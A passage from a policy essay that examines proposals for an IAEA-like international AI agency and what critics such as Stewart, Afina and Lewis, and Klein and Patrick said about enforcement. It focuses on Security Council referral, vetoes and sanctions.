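Guterres was no more specific. Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) quotes him as favouring an agency "inspired by" the IAEA. He said only member states could create such an agency. In July he told the Security Council that a new UN body could be modelled on the IAEA, the aviation agency or the climate panel. The climate panel has no inspectors and doesn't punish anyone, so he can't have been committed to the IAEA's procedure.

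An essay from CIRSD, a policy institute in Belgrade, groups Altman, Marcus and Chowdhury together as supporters of an IAEA-like organisation. Their own proposals all use the IAEA comparison but differ on what the organisation should be able to do.

| Who made the comparison | What they attached to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Inspections, audits, tests, and limits on deployment and security |
| Altman, on tour | Guard rails for a dangerous technology |
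| Marcus and Reuel | Inspection rights |
| Ho and colleagues | Inspections of data centres and, separately, a fuel bank |
| Guterres | An agency "inspired by" the IAEA |
| Trager and colleagues, describing others | Inspections and referral to the Security Council |

The loose reading therefore fits OpenAI best, if one adds the few powers it did name. OpenAI may have expected governments to settle the rest, including whether to involve the Council. It would be unfair to credit OpenAI with a referral mechanism or to blame it for choosing a slow one.

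### What critics of the comparison said about enforcement

Most critics of the nuclear comparison focused on earlier steps, such as whether governments would agree to an agency and whether inspectors could find anything.

Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, wrote in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (*Bulletin*, 9 June 2023) that states need to agree that a threat is credible, and what it consists of, before they will act together. He thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Digital Watch's summary of his article, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds that private companies dominate AI and that AI is harder to safeguard than nuclear material because it is intangible.

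Stewart's point about consensus also applies to penalties. The Council can impose sanctions only after deciding that a situation threatens international peace. If its members disagree about whether a large training run is dangerous, they will not act on proof that someone carried one out. An AI treaty could help by setting a compute threshold, but the Council would still have to decide for itself whether there was a threat.

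In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House later that month, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected mainly that AI is hard to contain or verify. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave traces inspectors can measure, while AI consists largely of software. Afina and Lewis did not mention the Security Council.

Their objection still matters for enforcement, because inspectors also have to convince governments of what they find. North Korea struggled to explain what the agency found in its plutonium samples. The evidence in the hypothetical case would be electricity use and computer records, and a friendly government could more easily accept an innocent explanation for it.

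Afina and Lewis were more positive about the IAEA's ability to change a violator's behaviour than the record justifies. They credited the agency with discovering several cases of noncompliance and, except in North Korea, contributing significantly to reversing them, including "thus far" in Iran. The progress in Iran has not lasted, and some of the reversals owed little to the agency's pressure. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, months before the Board reported it to the Council. Romania's violations took place under a dictatorship that had already fallen when the new government asked the agency to investigate. The Council did not need to force either country to comply.

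Afina and Lewis preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a medicine and can withdraw its approval. Because the FDA is a national agency, the comparison doesn't imply a role for the Security Council. They also suggested an international body, drawing on the example of the climate panel, that would collect data and support negotiations. Like Trager and colleagues, they would let governments punish companies, but they proposed no trade bans against a government that failed to act.

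*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a UN University working paper from September 2023, warns that nobody can simply "copy-paste" an existing institution for AI. It also points out that a few companies, mostly American, have most of the computing power and safety expertise, which limits what the UN can regulate. If the Security Council received a disputed case, it might have to rely on experts from the accused company or its competitors to explain the evidence.

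Other critics doubted that governments would create an agency in time. CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) calls that hope "likely a pipe dream", citing the history and current state of nuclear arms control.

By March 2024, when Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick published *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* with the Carnegie Endowment, many experts expected several overlapping institutions instead of one agency. They describe the authority OpenAI had proposed as "empowered by the world community to enforce safety standards". OpenAI had written only that the authority could test for compliance with safety standards, and had not said who would empower it. Klein and Patrick, like Trager and colleagues, therefore made the proposal sound more complete than it was.

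They note that the IAEA reports to the Security Council, then give two main reasons why its model transfers poorly to AI. First, nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large projects, while most AI is easy to distribute and private companies develop it. Second, the danger from artificial general intelligence is still theoretical, and the United States and China are racing each other without the fear of mutual destruction that eventually led Washington and Moscow to negotiate. The second reason helps explain why either country might use its Security Council veto, although neither reason is about the veto itself.

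Klein and Patrick write that any AI version of the IAEA would have to specify the legal responsibilities of the large technology companies, a gap that a referral clause would need to fill. The Council can act against companies as well as states. Its first sanctions on Iran required every UN member to freeze the assets of listed companies and officials. It could order the same freeze against an AI developer if no permanent member vetoed it.

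They also question whether withholding technology would work as a penalty. Countries accepted strict conditions on nuclear technology partly because they had no other supplier. If Western governments attached similar conditions to AI, some countries might turn to China.

The comparison has survived these objections. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had held up the IAEA as a guiding example. It also argues that the nuclear framework "inflates expectations", which is certainly true of enforcement.

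### Proposals that did send cases to the Council

Of the better-known 2023 proposals, Miotti's November treaty came closest to recommending referral to the Security Council, although its Article II.5 would have states report their suspicions to the Council without a prior finding. Writers had published dozens of proposals for AI institutions by then, so less prominent ones may have gone further.

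Miotti's clause leaves the veto in place. If the United States reported a Chinese project, China could veto any sanctions. The UN Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but that rule does not cover sanctions or force, and the Council has rarely applied it in recent decades. Reporting the project would therefore bring publicity and perhaps a debate, which a government could also get without the treaty.

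Nindler's older proposal, under which the Security Council would authorise force, is closer to the full IAEA procedure, but any permanent member could veto the authorisation.

The Council could also act before anyone breaks a rule. Klein and Patrick point out that it has accepted the FATF's standards against money laundering, which began with a small group of rich countries. In 2005 the Council strongly urged every UN member to follow them. It could endorse an AI standard in the same way, perhaps one written by the countries that founded the IAIO. A permanent member could veto the endorsement, but it would have less reason to do so than in a dispute about sanctions, because no country would have been accused yet.
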